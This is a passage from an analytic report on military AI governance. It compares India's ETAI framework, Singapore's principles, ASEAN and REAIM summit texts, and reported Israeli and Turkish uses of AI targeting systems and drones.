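Japan's defence ministry uses technical tests to check that a weapon stays within limits that law and policy have already set. India and Singapore built their military AI principles mainly from such tests. Both lists cover whether a system works, keeps working under attack and is safe. Neither list has a separate principle on the ability to switch a system off, and India's has none on human responsibility.

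Unlike Australia, Canada and Japan, neither India nor Singapore has joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 does not require them to review the legality of new weapons. They can still do so, but without that treaty duty, more depends on their own rules.

### India's framework for evaluators

General Anil Chauhan, India's Chief of Defence Staff, and Samir Kamat, chairman of the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), launched the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework on 17 October 2024. The Scientific Analysis Group, a DRDO laboratory that works on cryptology, wrote it. According to IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, Chauhan said at the launch that he wanted systems that work as intended and withstand attacks by adversaries.

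ETAI has five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The framework sets criteria under these principles for judging whether a system is trustworthy. Separate guidelines list specific measures for developers to take while building a system so that it can meet the criteria.

The launch announcement names the principles without defining them, but engineers use most of these words in fairly settled ways. Suppose a team is building software that finds army trucks in drone video. An evaluator could check reliability by counting the software's mistakes on footage the team did not use in training, and robustness by adding fog or painting a truck with a pattern designed to fool the model. Security would cover whether an enemy could tamper with the training data. A fairness test might compare how often the model mistakes civilian trucks for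 military ones in different regions.

Suma Varughese, a DRDO director general, called ETAI a risk-based assessment framework. In such a framework, evaluators demand more evidence where a failure would do more harm, so software that schedules truck repairs would face lighter checks than software that selects targets. The announcement does not list the risk levels or identify who assigns them, which matters because a team that could choose its own level would have a reason to choose a low one.

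Varughese also said that the principles, criteria and measures were "equally applicable to other sectors". That is convenient for a company selling to both hospitals and the army, but a framework general enough to cover both hospitals and missiles can give a commander little guidance on when to attack.

None of ETAI's five principles directly matches the American principles "responsible" and "governable". Its criteria may still cover them, for instance by treating an off switch as a safety measure. But the five principles do not require a team to name who is accountable for a mistaken strike. Unlike the Pentagon's list, India's includes privacy, which matters more for surveillance and personnel records than for finding enemy radar.

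### Who applies it

In India, the Defence AI Council gives strategic guidance on military AI, and the Defence AI Project Agency helps the army, navy and air force carry it out. Gowri (2025), in *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*, describes both bodies as part of a sound institutional foundation but finds that the system "lacks explicit, enforceable regulatory mechanisms". It relies on internal practices that nobody is penalised for ignoring. Gowri, a researcher at the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies in Delhi, adds that the defence and intelligence organisations each build their AI separately, and that money and skilled staff are scarce.

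The DRDO is to play a key role in implementing ETAI. It also develops military AI in its own laboratories, including the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, so the evaluators of those systems may work for the same organisation as the developers. Such evaluators would understand the technology, but they might be reluctant to delay their own organisation's projects.

A check at the point of purchase would be stronger. India revised its defence procurement rules in April 2024, six months before the launch of ETAI, and they now have a chapter that covers AI projects. Gowri describes both in the same few pages but does not suggest that a system must pass ETAI to qualify under the procurement rules. Gowri was writing about a year after the launch and gives no example of a system that the framework stopped or changed.

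In 2025, India's diplomats told the UN that India "is developing" ETAI, although General Chauhan had already launched it. They may have worded this carelessly, or the DRDO may still have been working out the details. Either way, Indian evaluators may not yet have been using ETAI routinely.

### Human judgement, under national control

That statement comes from the *UNSG Submission*, India's response to the Secretary-General's request for views on military AI. In it, Indian diplomats called human judgement and oversight "essential to mitigate risks and ensure compliance" with IHL. Three paragraphs later, they offered the five principles that Indian scientists had set out in ETAI as a foundation for international discussion of regulation, without mentioning that human judgement is not among them.

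India supports regulating military AI on several conditions. The rules should apply to the uses of AI, not to the technology or its components. They should not "stigmatise" the technology or restrict access to it for development. They should also take account of existing legal obligations and national capacities, and respect "national jurisdiction and competence".

The last condition could greatly weaken a rule. If a treaty required human judgement in every attack, India could accept it and still insist that only Indian officials, not foreign inspectors, decide whether a particular drone gives its operator enough control. India did not spell out this reading, and most states guard their weapons programmes in much the same way. But the condition is consistent with India's vote against the General Assembly's December 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons and its decision not to endorse the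 2026 REAIM text.

India's insistence on regulating use reflects its experience after its nuclear tests in 1974 and 1998, when other governments restricted its access to advanced technology, including goods with civilian uses. Limits on AI components could hurt India again. Gowri points out that India runs open-source language models on Western cloud services, and calls for Indian models and infrastructure to replace them.

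India also endorsed the view that AI could improve compliance with IHL. If that is right, more accurate weapons are more lawful, and a framework for testing accuracy covers part of the legal assessment that other states assign to lawyers.

### Singapore's four risks

Singapore had announced four "preliminary" principles three years earlier, when Ng Eng Hen, then its defence minister, spoke at a technology summit in October 2021. Ng (2021), in *Welcome Address by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, praised the US-led AI Partnership for Defense for promoting responsible military AI. He also cited Singapore's civilian framework for AI governance, which drew on work at the OECD and the European Commission.

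In its own UN submission of 2025, Singapore explained that it had consulted technologists, military planners, international lawyers and policy specialists. It attached each principle to a risk:

- Responsible: the risk is emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that arises without anyone designing it. Each system needs clearly stated uses, and the people who build it share responsibility for its results with those who use it.
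- Reliable: the risk is error. Developers should test a system to a level that suits its intended use, minimise unintended bias and make its output consistent.
- Robust: the risk is that an enemy exploits the system. Designers should plan for cyberattacks and for inputs crafted to fool a model. They should also document development well enough to help explain what the system does.
- Safe: the risk is failure where safety is critical. A system should be safe for the platform that carries it and for the "surrounding assets and personnel".

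The legal scholar Rain Liivoja, in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (2025), compares this list with those of the United States, Britain and NATO and finds that it shares their terminology but has a narrower and clearer focus on managing risk. The pairings below are approximate, and ETAI's are based on its headings alone.

| United States, 2020 | Singapore, 2021 | India, 2024 |
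|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Responsible | No separate principle |
| Equitable | Bias comes under "reliable" | Fairness |
| Traceable | Documentation comes under "robust" | Transparency |
| Reliable | Reliable, robust, safe | Reliability and robustness; safety and security |
| Governable | No separate principle | No separate principle |
| No equivalent | No equivalent | Privacy |

"Responsible", in the first row, means different things in the two lists. The Pentagon uses it to mean that people exercise judgment and care. Singapore kept the word but used it to cover the requirement for well-defined uses, which the Pentagon puts under "reliable". Singapore also made developers responsible alongside users. That could help after a mistaken strike, because the officer who relied on the software would not be the only one to answer for it. But the developers could also blame the officer for using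 the system outside its intended use, while the officer blames them for behaviour that no manual described. Singapore has not explained how it would divide responsibility between them.

Liivoja remarks that some principles in these lists are "more prudential than ethical", and "safe" is a good example. Even without ethical principles, a navy has a practical reason to make sure that a ship's defensive drone will not hit the ship's own bridge. The four principles do not mention civilians, though Singapore says elsewhere in the submission that more precise AI could spare them.

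The lack of an off switch matters less for Singapore than for India. Although an off switch is not a separate heading in Singapore's own list, Singapore endorsed the Political Declaration, which calls for one, in 2023. India did not endorse the Declaration.

Singapore said that the four principles have "informed" how it develops, tests and deploys military AI and trains people to use it. It did not name an office that applies them or a project they changed. In *Remarks by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, Ng (2024) endorsed the Blueprint for Action in Seoul because, he said, it was "aligned to our national and defence sector blueprint". Singapore could support the text without changing anything at home, as states often can with documents they helped to prepare.

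Singapore's diplomacy is more open than India's. Singapore would welcome a UN working group on military AI that is open to all member states, and it describes multilateral rules as critical to the survival of small states. It has also moved closer to American forces. In 2024 its defence ministry, MINDEF, signed a statement of intent with the United States to cooperate on data, analytics and AI, a year after setting up a joint AI laboratory with France.

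### What reached South-East Asia's defence ministers

ASEAN's defence ministers adopted their first statement on military AI in Penang, Malaysia, on 26 February 2025. They recognised a need for safeguards, including safeguards for "human judgement and control over the use of force". They also listed dangers that neither Singapore's principles nor ETAI's headings cover, including an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict.

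The statement has four commitments. In the first, the ministers promise to promote accountable and responsible use of AI, and to ensure that accountability and responsibility "can never be transferred to machines". The second is to raise the technological capabilities of ASEAN's armed forces through training, joint research and technology transfer. The third and fourth assign the topic of AI to existing networks and expert groups, mostly ones that work on cyber security.

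Little of this wording came from Singapore's list. ASEAN (2025) cited the General Assembly's resolution on military AI and the region's own guide to AI ethics, but not Singapore's four principles. The ministers applied only one of Singapore's four adjectives, "responsible", to AI. Liivoja notes that the rule against transferring responsibility to machines was already in the CCW expert group's guiding principles and the Seoul Blueprint.

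Singapore helped put the subject on the agenda. It co-hosted the Asian consultations before the Seoul summit, and Ng urged his colleagues in Penang to cooperate on AI. But the paper that Singapore and Thailand jointly submitted there was about protecting undersea infrastructure, according to MINDEF's *Singapore Affirms Commitment to Regional Cooperation in Addressing Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Singapore seems to have been more successful at getting other countries interested in the topic than at spreading its principles.

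The part about limits soon disappeared from the ministers' statements. ADMM (2025), a declaration from their annual meeting in October 2025, welcomed the Penang statement for promoting collaboration "to enhance collective defence capabilities in AI" but did not mention responsible use. The next day the ministers met their counterparts from eight other countries, including the United States, China, Russia and India. The resulting statement, ADMM-Plus (2025), did not mention AI.

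Acharya's point about ASEAN's rule against interference helps explain this, because members find it easier to share training and technology than to judge each other's weapons. Members also have very different levels of military AI, and a state with almost none has more to gain from technical help than from a rule on its use.

Defence research institutes from nine ASEAN states met in Thailand in August 2025, and NADI's *Chairman's Report of Track II Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions* (2025) records several proposals for a regional code. A researcher from Brunei's defence ministry thought the Penang statement fell short of comprehensive governance and ethical safeguards. An Indonesian admiral proposed a binding code of conduct with operational limits, and the Malaysian institute wanted binding regional policies in the long term. A brigadier general from Myanmar warned that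 ASEAN's habits of consensus and non-interference could slow its work on AI security.

Singapore now has a chance to take these ideas up, because it became chair of the ASEAN defence ministers' meetings on 29 October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Singapore takes over ASEAN defence meetings chairmanship from the Philippines*, 2026). However, its plans for 2027 focus on cyberspace. In *Opening Remarks by Permanent Secretary (Defence), Mr Joseph Leong*, Leong (2026) promised a regional cyber exercise and guidelines to help ASEAN's armed forces carry out eleven UN norms on behaviour in cyberspace. He spoke at length about who is accountable for AI agents that may carry out "lethal tasks", but he did not propose regional principles for them. The cyber guidelines could still serve as a model, because they would turn a non-binding UN list into instructions for defence ministries.

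### Reliability as restraint

In emphasising reliability, India and Singapore arguably chose the part of the imported doctrine most likely to change a weapon. An evaluator can count how often a model confuses an ambulance with an army truck, but nobody can measure "appropriate" judgment in the same way. A programme manager may argue with a lawyer about ethics for months, but will find it harder to dispute a missile's repeated misses. Commanders also have their own reasons to reject a weapon that fails, so reliability testing has support inside the army. Meyer and Rowan's account also suggests that reliability is the principle least prone to decoupling.

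This view has some legal support. IHL does not expressly require weapons to be reliable, as Liivoja explains, but it does require constant care to spare civilians. An operator who cannot predict what a system will do can hardly take that care. A failed reliability test may therefore indicate that forces could not use the weapon lawfully.

However, testing restrains militaries only if someone sets a pass mark and has the power to reject systems that fall below it. India's five principles and Singapore's four don't set a pass mark or give anyone that power. In 2021 Ng asked his audience whether they could tolerate mistakes that were "ultra-low statistically" but killed innocent people. Singapore's principles require testing "to a level appropriate" for the use, which leaves that question to whoever decides what is appropriate.

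Error rates can also mislead when AI raises the number of attacks. A targeting staff that approves 20 targets a day and gets one in a hundred wrong makes a mistake about every five days. Software that gets only one in a thousand wrong but proposes a thousand targets a day, roughly the pace reported for the start of the American war with Iran, makes about one mistake a day. An evaluator who tested the software target by target would easily pass it, even though it makes five times as many mistakes as the staff.

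Some attacks are wrong even when nothing malfunctions. The software may correctly identify a truck as military while a family shelters beside it. Counting correctly identified trucks does not show whether an attack would be proportionate. Evaluators could help by testing whether the software also detects the family, but a person would still have to weigh the family's lives against the value of the truck.

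A good test result can become a reason to remove the human supervisor. Gowri describes adoption in stages: people first take part throughout, then supervise and step in when necessary, and finally leave the system to run almost alone once there is "sufficient confidence in system performance and safety". Gowri presents this progression as responsible, but it is one researcher's view, from an article on managing business data, and India has not adopted it as policy. It also conflicts with India's statement to the UN that human judgement is essential. Yet ETAI's five headings would not prevent this progression, because a system could score well under all of them with nobody supervising it.

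This evidence suggests that reliability testing can hold back a weapon that is not ready, and this is probably the easiest form of restraint to enforce. Once the weapon works, testing no longer restrains its use. India and Singapore would then have to rely on rules outside their lists of principles, such as international humanitarian law, their rules of engagement and, for Singapore, the Political Declaration it has endorsed.

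## South Korea, the Netherlands and the REAIM summits

India and Singapore rely on rules outside their own principles to determine when people must control a working weapon. The Netherlands and South Korea have tried to write such rules with other states. They founded the REAIM summits, which produced non-binding texts in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The A Coruña text has the most practical advice and the fewest endorsements of the three.

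### Why two American allies built a forum

DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) traces the first summit, held in The Hague, to a 2021 motion in the Dutch parliament that called on the government to work on a treaty on autonomous weapons. In June 2022 the Dutch government (2022) wrote that states had no common definition of an autonomous weapon system, no shared understanding of "meaningful human control" and no consensus on the need for a ban. A summit on military AI in general could go ahead without settling these questions, and it could cover decision-support systems as well as weapons. The summit produced a declaration rather than the treaty the motion had asked for.

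Both hosts also wanted influence. At the REAIM summit's closing event, Dutch foreign minister Hoekstra (2023) warned that countries that leave AI to others are leaving their future to others. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) called the country a "global pivotal state" and counted the Seoul summit and a civilian AI summit that May as part of its leadership on AI norms.

The United States endorsed the first two REAIM texts, so neither the Dutch nor the South Korean government was defying Washington. The United States also used the meeting in The Hague to present its own Political Declaration, for which Dutch Foreign Minister Wopke Hoekstra thanked it from the stage. The summits gave the two allies a say in rules that the Pentagon might otherwise have written alone, but nobody had planned for an American withdrawal.

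### Three ideas in three texts

| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | "Human oversight" of AI systems | Appropriate human involvement, with measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force" | Decision-support systems should support human judgement and not replace it; the degree of involvement depends on context |
| Accountability | Humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions | The same, and responsibility can never pass to machines | States and individuals answer for actions and omissions; audit trails, incident reports and clear chains of command |
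| Nuclear weapons | No mention | Human control of all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use | No mention |

The wording on human control became stronger in Seoul and weaker in A Coruña. The Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) asked only for oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". That phrase could lead an engineer to design screens for tired officers, but a commander could also use it as an excuse to check less. The Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024) added human control over the use of force, the closest the summits have come to the language of treaty supporters.

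That phrase is missing from the Pathways to Action of 2026. The document instead lists factors that should determine the "appropriate" degree of human involvement, including the setting, the system's capabilities, the operator's training and fatigue, and "the risks and benefits involved". This is close to the American standard of appropriate human judgment, although the United States declined to endorse the document at the summit. The 2026 text improves on the American directive in one respect, by including a rule specifically for decision-support systems. An officer who approves a computer's targets every few seconds has arguably let the software replace human judgment. But the text sets no minimum time for a check, so a ministry could also argue that the officer's click is enough.

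The texts became steadily more specific about accountability. After a mistaken strike, an investigator relying on the 2023 text could say only that some human was responsible. If the forces involved had followed the 2026 text, the investigator would have audit trails, an incident report and a record of who held which role in the chain of command. But the commitment became looser. In 2023 the endorsing states wrote that "we will work to ensure" human accountability, while in 2026 they "invite all stakeholders, as applicable" to do so. Several of the most useful measures in the 2026 text, such as digital forensics, are only things to "consider".

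The language on legal reviews of weapons also became stronger with each summit. The Call to Action does not mention them, the Blueprint encourages states to develop procedures for them, and the Pathways text asks states to conduct them. This partly fills a gap that Sweijs and Romansky found in most international initiatives on AI. The Pathways text asks only for reviews consistent with a state's existing obligations, so a country outside Additional Protocol I takes on no new duty. It omits the Seoul Blueprint's statement that work on responsible AI should not "hamper" research and innovation.

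The nuclear sentence appeared only once and was absent in 2026. It is nearly the same as a passage that the United States had removed from its Political Declaration in November 2023. In *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu find the 2026 absence unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they use their arsenals. All of these states voted against or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear weapons.

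That explanation is incomplete, because the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan all endorsed the Blueprint with the nuclear sentence in it, according to the list in Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). They could evidently accept a non-binding sentence, but they were unlikely to accept the binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons that an expert commission set up by the Dutch recommended in September 2025.

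*The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, by Afina, summarises five regional consultations that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, ran for the hosts in 2025. Several Latin American and Caribbean governments, whose region is a nuclear-weapon-free zone, opposed the nuclear sentence from the other direction, because it might make the weapons seem legitimate. If the drafters dropped the sentence to win these governments over, they gained little, since only Chile, Ecuador and Panama from that region have endorsed the 2026 text.

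### Who endorsed, and who stopped

At the first summit, Hoekstra announced more than 60 endorsements, while RSIS puts the number at more than 50. China and the United States both signed, and Courthouse News reported that twenty countries present had not. Lee's *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military* reports that 96 countries sent government representatives to the Seoul summit. The Blueprint was endorsed by 61 countries, including the United States. China sent a delegation but did not endorse it.

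Only 35 of the 85 countries attending the A Coruña summit had endorsed the declaration by the close, and neither the United States nor China was among them (Reuters, in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026). The number reached 40 by late February. The Spanish foreign ministry's online list, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has 45 names.

Those 45 states are about 23 per cent of UN members, down from nearly 32 per cent for the Blueprint, so support has fallen further below Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point of a third.

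The list of endorsers only partly follows alliances. Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, Britain and France endorsed the text, as did Ukraine, Türkiye and Pakistan. India, Israel, Belarus and Kazakhstan did not. Pakistan, which co-hosted the consultation for West Asia and the Middle East, has therefore endorsed a text that India, its main rival, has not. A Pakistani general could reasonably object to accepting a limit that Indian forces have not accepted, although the objection matters less because the text is non-binding.

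NATO members also split, with 24 of the 32 endorsing, according to the Spanish list. Dependence on American protection against Russia might explain why Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are missing from the list, although Finland and Norway also border Russia and both endorsed.

### Explanations for the fall

Several delegates in A Coruña told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made governments hesitant to sign joint texts. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 rewrite of the Pentagon's directive, makes the same argument with Kahn in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. They add that the American and Chinese delegations were much smaller in A Coruña than in Seoul. They think a government unsure of its standing with the great powers will avoid statements of principle that those powers might oppose.

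This is plausible for some states, but the tension could also have the opposite effect. RSIS lists fear that the United States might annex Greenland among the causes of the rift, and Denmark, which had the most to lose from an annexation, endorsed the text.

Afina, who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. If she is right, the fall in endorsements is partly good news, because it means some governments that would sign a vague text recognised that a specific one might require something of them. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which states want responsible limits but fear falling behind adversaries that don't adopt them.

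Mundane causes probably matter too. The summit had slipped from 2025 to 2026, and RSIS thinks the process lost momentum. In the consultations, officials said that some endorsements needed clearance from several ministries, that different ministries of the same government received rival invitations, and that a few states saw a draft of the Blueprint only at the summit. The number of endorsing states rose from 35 to 45 after the summit, which suggests that some of the missing states were just slow.

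Many governments told UNIDIR that states should hold formal talks at the UN, where the rules of procedure are clear, and some saw REAIM as led by the West. RSIS calls it misleading to blame the UN for the poor result, because the Netherlands and South Korea themselves sponsored the General Assembly's two resolutions on military AI. But a foreign ministry with only one official covering military AI can still send that person only to the UN.

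### What governments said they had done

The consultations also covered the summits' domestic effects. Officials reported that the first two texts had informed national strategies, guidelines for armed forces and Article 36 reviews. Many African strategies dated from 2024 and 2025, which participants took as a sign that the 2024 consultations had prompted them.

Two things weaken this evidence. First, the officials were reporting on their own governments at meetings arranged by the summits' hosts, and South Korea and Spain funded the study. Second, Afina records that states with an existing national policy found it easier to endorse, while those without one often held back. In the first group, the policy came before the endorsement, as it did in Singapore.

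A tabletop exercise showed priorities more clearly. Participants imagined buying three AI capabilities: an electronic warfare system, a swarm of surveillance drones, and a decision-support upgrade for battle-management software. They voted on which of ten safeguards mattered most for each purchase. For the decision-support upgrade, they favoured repeated legal reviews, reliable performance, and access to information about how the supplier had built and tested the system. These are sensible choices for software that proposes targets, especially since some participants worried that a foreign supplier's training data would not reflect local conditions.

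Third-party review drew few votes for any of the three, and participants worried about confidentiality. Those in West Asia and the Middle East wanted the supplier to hand over all maintenance, though many of them admitted that their forces lacked the skills to do it. Governments thus seem more willing to ask a supplier for documents than to let an outsider judge a weapon. This is understandable given their need for secrecy, but it means that ministries are left to check themselves.

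### The hosts' own forces

South Korea has succeeded in spreading its principles for military AI abroad, but it does not appear to have published a separate ethics code for its own armed forces. In a 2025 submission to the UN on military AI other than autonomous weapons, it listed six principles that repeat those of the Seoul Blueprint almost word for word. National principles announced in August 2026 cover AI in industry and everyday life and have no legal force, as The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026) reported.

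South Korea's defence ministry set up a Defense Data and AI Committee in 2024 as its highest decision-making body on AI, and a Defense AI Policy team in 2025. According to MLex's *South Korea to restructure defense ministry to drive military AI adoption* (2025), the cabinet then approved a new assistant minister to speed up AI adoption and oversee areas that need it, such as logistics and force development. The ministry's AI policy review in late 2025 included teams of crewed and uncrewed systems and better access for companies to defence data.

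The most promising Korean work is technical. Digital Watch's *Defence AI Centre at heart of Korean strategy* describes a group of about thirty experts, some from the arms procurement agency, who are drafting safety and reliability standards for AI weapons. If the agency refused to buy weapons that failed those standards, South Korea would have a working check on them, though reliability testing would have the same limits as it does in India and Singapore. Abroad, South Korea calls binding instruments on military AI "premature" and warns that restrictive debate may stifle innovation.

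The Dutch forces have somewhat more written policy. Four months after the first summit, the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de Minister en Staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2023) presented parliament with an AI strategy running to 2027. The ministry had written a policy on algorithms and was setting up oversight with its data protection officer and its security authority. Such officials are well placed to protect soldiers' records and military secrets, but they have less reason to check whether a target list endangers civilians.

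The ministry also promised to keep "meaningful human control". The Dutch government had told its advisers a year earlier that states did not agree on what the term meant. The letter to parliament does not define it, so a Dutch programme manager could cite the principle without knowing what it requires.

The clearest statement of what Dutch officials want is *Toespraak staatssecretaris Boswijk bij International Catholic Legislators Network te Rome*, an August 2026 speech by the state secretary for defence (Boswijk, 2026). Boswijk had recently spent two hours in a Ukrainian drone command post, where a wall counter of Russian deaths rose by 71. He said that humans must stay in the loop. He also praised a Ukrainian attack that had retaken a position with only robots and drones, and said he was "all for" working that way if it kept Dutch troops out of trenches. "But I need a legal framework too,"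 he added, because he did not want soldiers reprimanded under unclear rules.

Boswijk was asking for law mainly to protect soldiers who use AI. Clear rules could also protect people on the other side if they prohibited some uses. A framework that only confirmed which uses are allowed would protect the soldiers without preventing any attacks.

| Question | South Korea | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
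| Is there a text? | Blueprint principles, repeated to the UN; no separate military code published | NATO's principles, an AI strategy and an algorithm policy |
| Is there a responsible office? | Defense Data and AI Committee; Defense AI Policy team | Data protection officer and security authority share oversight of algorithms |
| Is there a review that can say no? | Article 36 review; safety standards in preparation | Article 36 review; no veto announced for those who oversee algorithms |
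| Is there a known case? | None disclosed | None disclosed |
| Does it support binding rules abroad? | Calls them premature | Motion in parliament sought a treaty in 2021; the state secretary wants a legal framework |

Britain and Japan have published more detailed rules than the Netherlands and South Korea, the founders of the summits. The 2026 text recommends that each state name a focal point such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". In Britain, 17 organisations already had such an officer, but neither founder appears to have announced one.

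### Whether to continue without the great powers

Horowitz and Kahn want the middle powers to continue the REAIM summits. Because middle powers created REAIM, they argue, they can keep inviting the United States and China without worrying whether either takes part. The summits could help smaller forces use AI safely and take over training work that the United States used to organise under the Political Declaration. Horowitz and Kahn also see REAIM as a way to connect UN diplomats, who mostly discuss restrictions, with militaries that are already buying the systems. Their goal, which is narrower than restraint, is to reduce risk "without constraining states from using this important technology".

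RSIS agreed that middle powers could sustain the process but doubted in February that anyone would host a fourth summit. Kenya now plans to host it in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027, according to its Ministry of Defence's *Kenya to Host Global Military AI Summit in 2027*, and Boswijk has said that the Netherlands will co-host. RSIS's advice to stop writing declarations and work on implementation still applies, because three texts already include requests for states to develop national rules and a fourth request would add little.

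A harder objection is that the decisions may move elsewhere. In June 2026 governments held their first UN meeting on military AI as a whole, a three-day exchange in Geneva (Klare 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from the Geneva policy centre GCSP, suggests that such exchanges could grow into a single forum for the subject, though the great powers' reluctance is likely to make this difficult. The great powers can also deal with each other directly, leaving middle powers no part in the wording. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

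Petrova's work on land mines suggests that rules can spread despite great-power opposition. The comparison overstates REAIM's strength, because the land-mine treaty banned a weapon and required members to destroy their stocks, while a state can endorse all three REAIM summit texts without giving up anything it owns.

The summits are more likely to matter through purchasing. Many governments at the UNIDIR consultations, particularly those from the global South, expect to buy military AI from abroad, and they asked for common guidance on what to demand of suppliers. UNIDIR is already looking for companies to help it write a framework for responsible industry behaviour (UNIDIR, 2026). Suppose ten of the 45 endorsing states refused to buy targeting software unless it kept a record of how it chose each target. A supplier in the United States, China or Türkiye would then have a commercial reason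 to include that feature, whatever its own government had signed. One small buyer could not insist on this, and even ten might give way if their only alternative were to go without the software.

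## Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine: principles in states that use the weapons

Few governments that endorse principles for military AI have used much of it in combat. Israel and Ukraine have, and Türkiye supplied an AI-equipped drone to one side in Libya's civil war.

Of the three states, Türkiye has endorsed the most texts. It agreed to NATO's six principles in 2021, and the U.S. State Department (2023) listed it among the states endorsing the Political Declaration in November 2023. Israel and Ukraine were not on that list, and Israel was still missing when the number of endorsing states reached 53, according to The Blaze. Türkiye and Ukraine are on the 2026 REAIM list kept by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, but Israel is not. None of the three appears to have published its own ethics principles for military AI.

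| State | Texts endorsed | Bound by Article 36 to review new weapons? | What it uses or sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Not on the November 2023 list for the Political Declaration or the 2026 REAIM list | No | Software that proposes people and buildings as targets |
| Türkiye | NATO principles, Political Declaration, 2026 REAIM text | No | Kargu-2 attack drones, for its own forces and for export |
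| Ukraine | 2026 REAIM text; not on the November 2023 list for the Political Declaration | Yes | Drones that steer themselves in the last stretch of flight |

### Israel: thousands of names and 20 seconds

Israel relied extensively on AI to plan and conduct its operations in Gaza, according to Goussac and Boulanin's SIPRI study, *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Two of the reported systems generate targets. According to Common Dreams' summary of the reporting, the Gospel marks buildings and can produce dozens of targets a day, while Lavender marks people.

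Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who described it in April 2024 for two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. He interviewed six unnamed sources in Israeli intelligence. According to The Conversation, the Guardian based its own report on the same sources, so the two reports do not independently confirm each other.

Abraham told Democracy Now! that Lavender listed as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that a program called "Where's Daddy?" helped Israeli forces find listed people when they were at home with their families. Early in the war, officers could adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or the reasons behind a name. In the extract in Longreads (2024), one source said he usually spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the person was male. The army reportedly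 knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups or none (Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza*).

A single officer spending 20 seconds on each name could approve 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people should not have been on it. This figure is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because Israeli forces did not attack everyone listed and also killed people who were never on the list.

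The army replied that the software's output is only advisory and that humans make the key targeting decisions, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported. According to Nover, in *Israel’s lethal AI*, the army did not deny that Lavender exists. The sources also said that a human approved each target, so their disagreement with the army is about how much work that person did.

### How a brief approval can count as human judgment

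If American forces had used Lavender in the same way, Directive 3000.09 would not have required senior review, because an officer approved each target. Even for the weapons it covers, the directive sets no minimum time for a decision and does not specify what the person must look at. An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds has exercised some judgment, and the command that wants the strike can decide that this level was "appropriate".

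The reported check was too narrow to catch the most important mistakes. It could catch a woman on the list but not a man with no link to any militant group, and the sources said that Lavender sometimes marked such people. To find that error, the officer would have needed the underlying intelligence and enough time to read it. Judging whether the attack was proportionate would also have required knowing who else was in the house.

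The army can reasonably answer that twenty seconds may be enough for a final confirmation if analysts have already spent days on the file, but Abraham's sources said that nobody required this earlier work. The share of names that officers rejected would be better evidence than the review time, but that figure is not public. If a tenth of the names were wrong and officers rejected almost none, their approval was a formality.

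The law on verifying targets is stricter than the ethics texts. Customary law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and it binds Israel even though Israel has not joined Additional Protocol I. A commander who could have allowed more time would struggle to argue that a 20-second check met that standard.

If the reports are accurate, someone also measured Lavender's error rate, and the army used the system anyway. Like the principles of India and Singapore, the reported procedure set no minimum accuracy that would have prevented its use.

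### Türkiye: the Kargu-2 and the Libya report

The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is a small four-rotor drone that one soldier can carry. It is a loitering munition, meaning it can wait over an area before diving on a target and exploding.

In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported that forces of the Government of National Accord, backed by Türkiye, had driven back Khalifa Haftar's forces the year before. It said that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys. The panel wrote that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". News outlets soon reported that killer robots might have hunted people for the first time.

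The UN experts described how the drones were programmed but did not show that any particular attack took place with the link to the operator cut. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that their report does not say for certain that such weapons killed anyone. Rešlová's teaching case on the Red Cross website, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reprints an analysis from The Verge in which the war scholar Jack McDonald says that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting. That makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

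Even that careful analysis misreads the UN experts, quoting them as writing that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drones. In the UN text, the phrase refers to the forces' Pantsir air-defence systems, so it is evidence of destroyed equipment and does not show how many people died.

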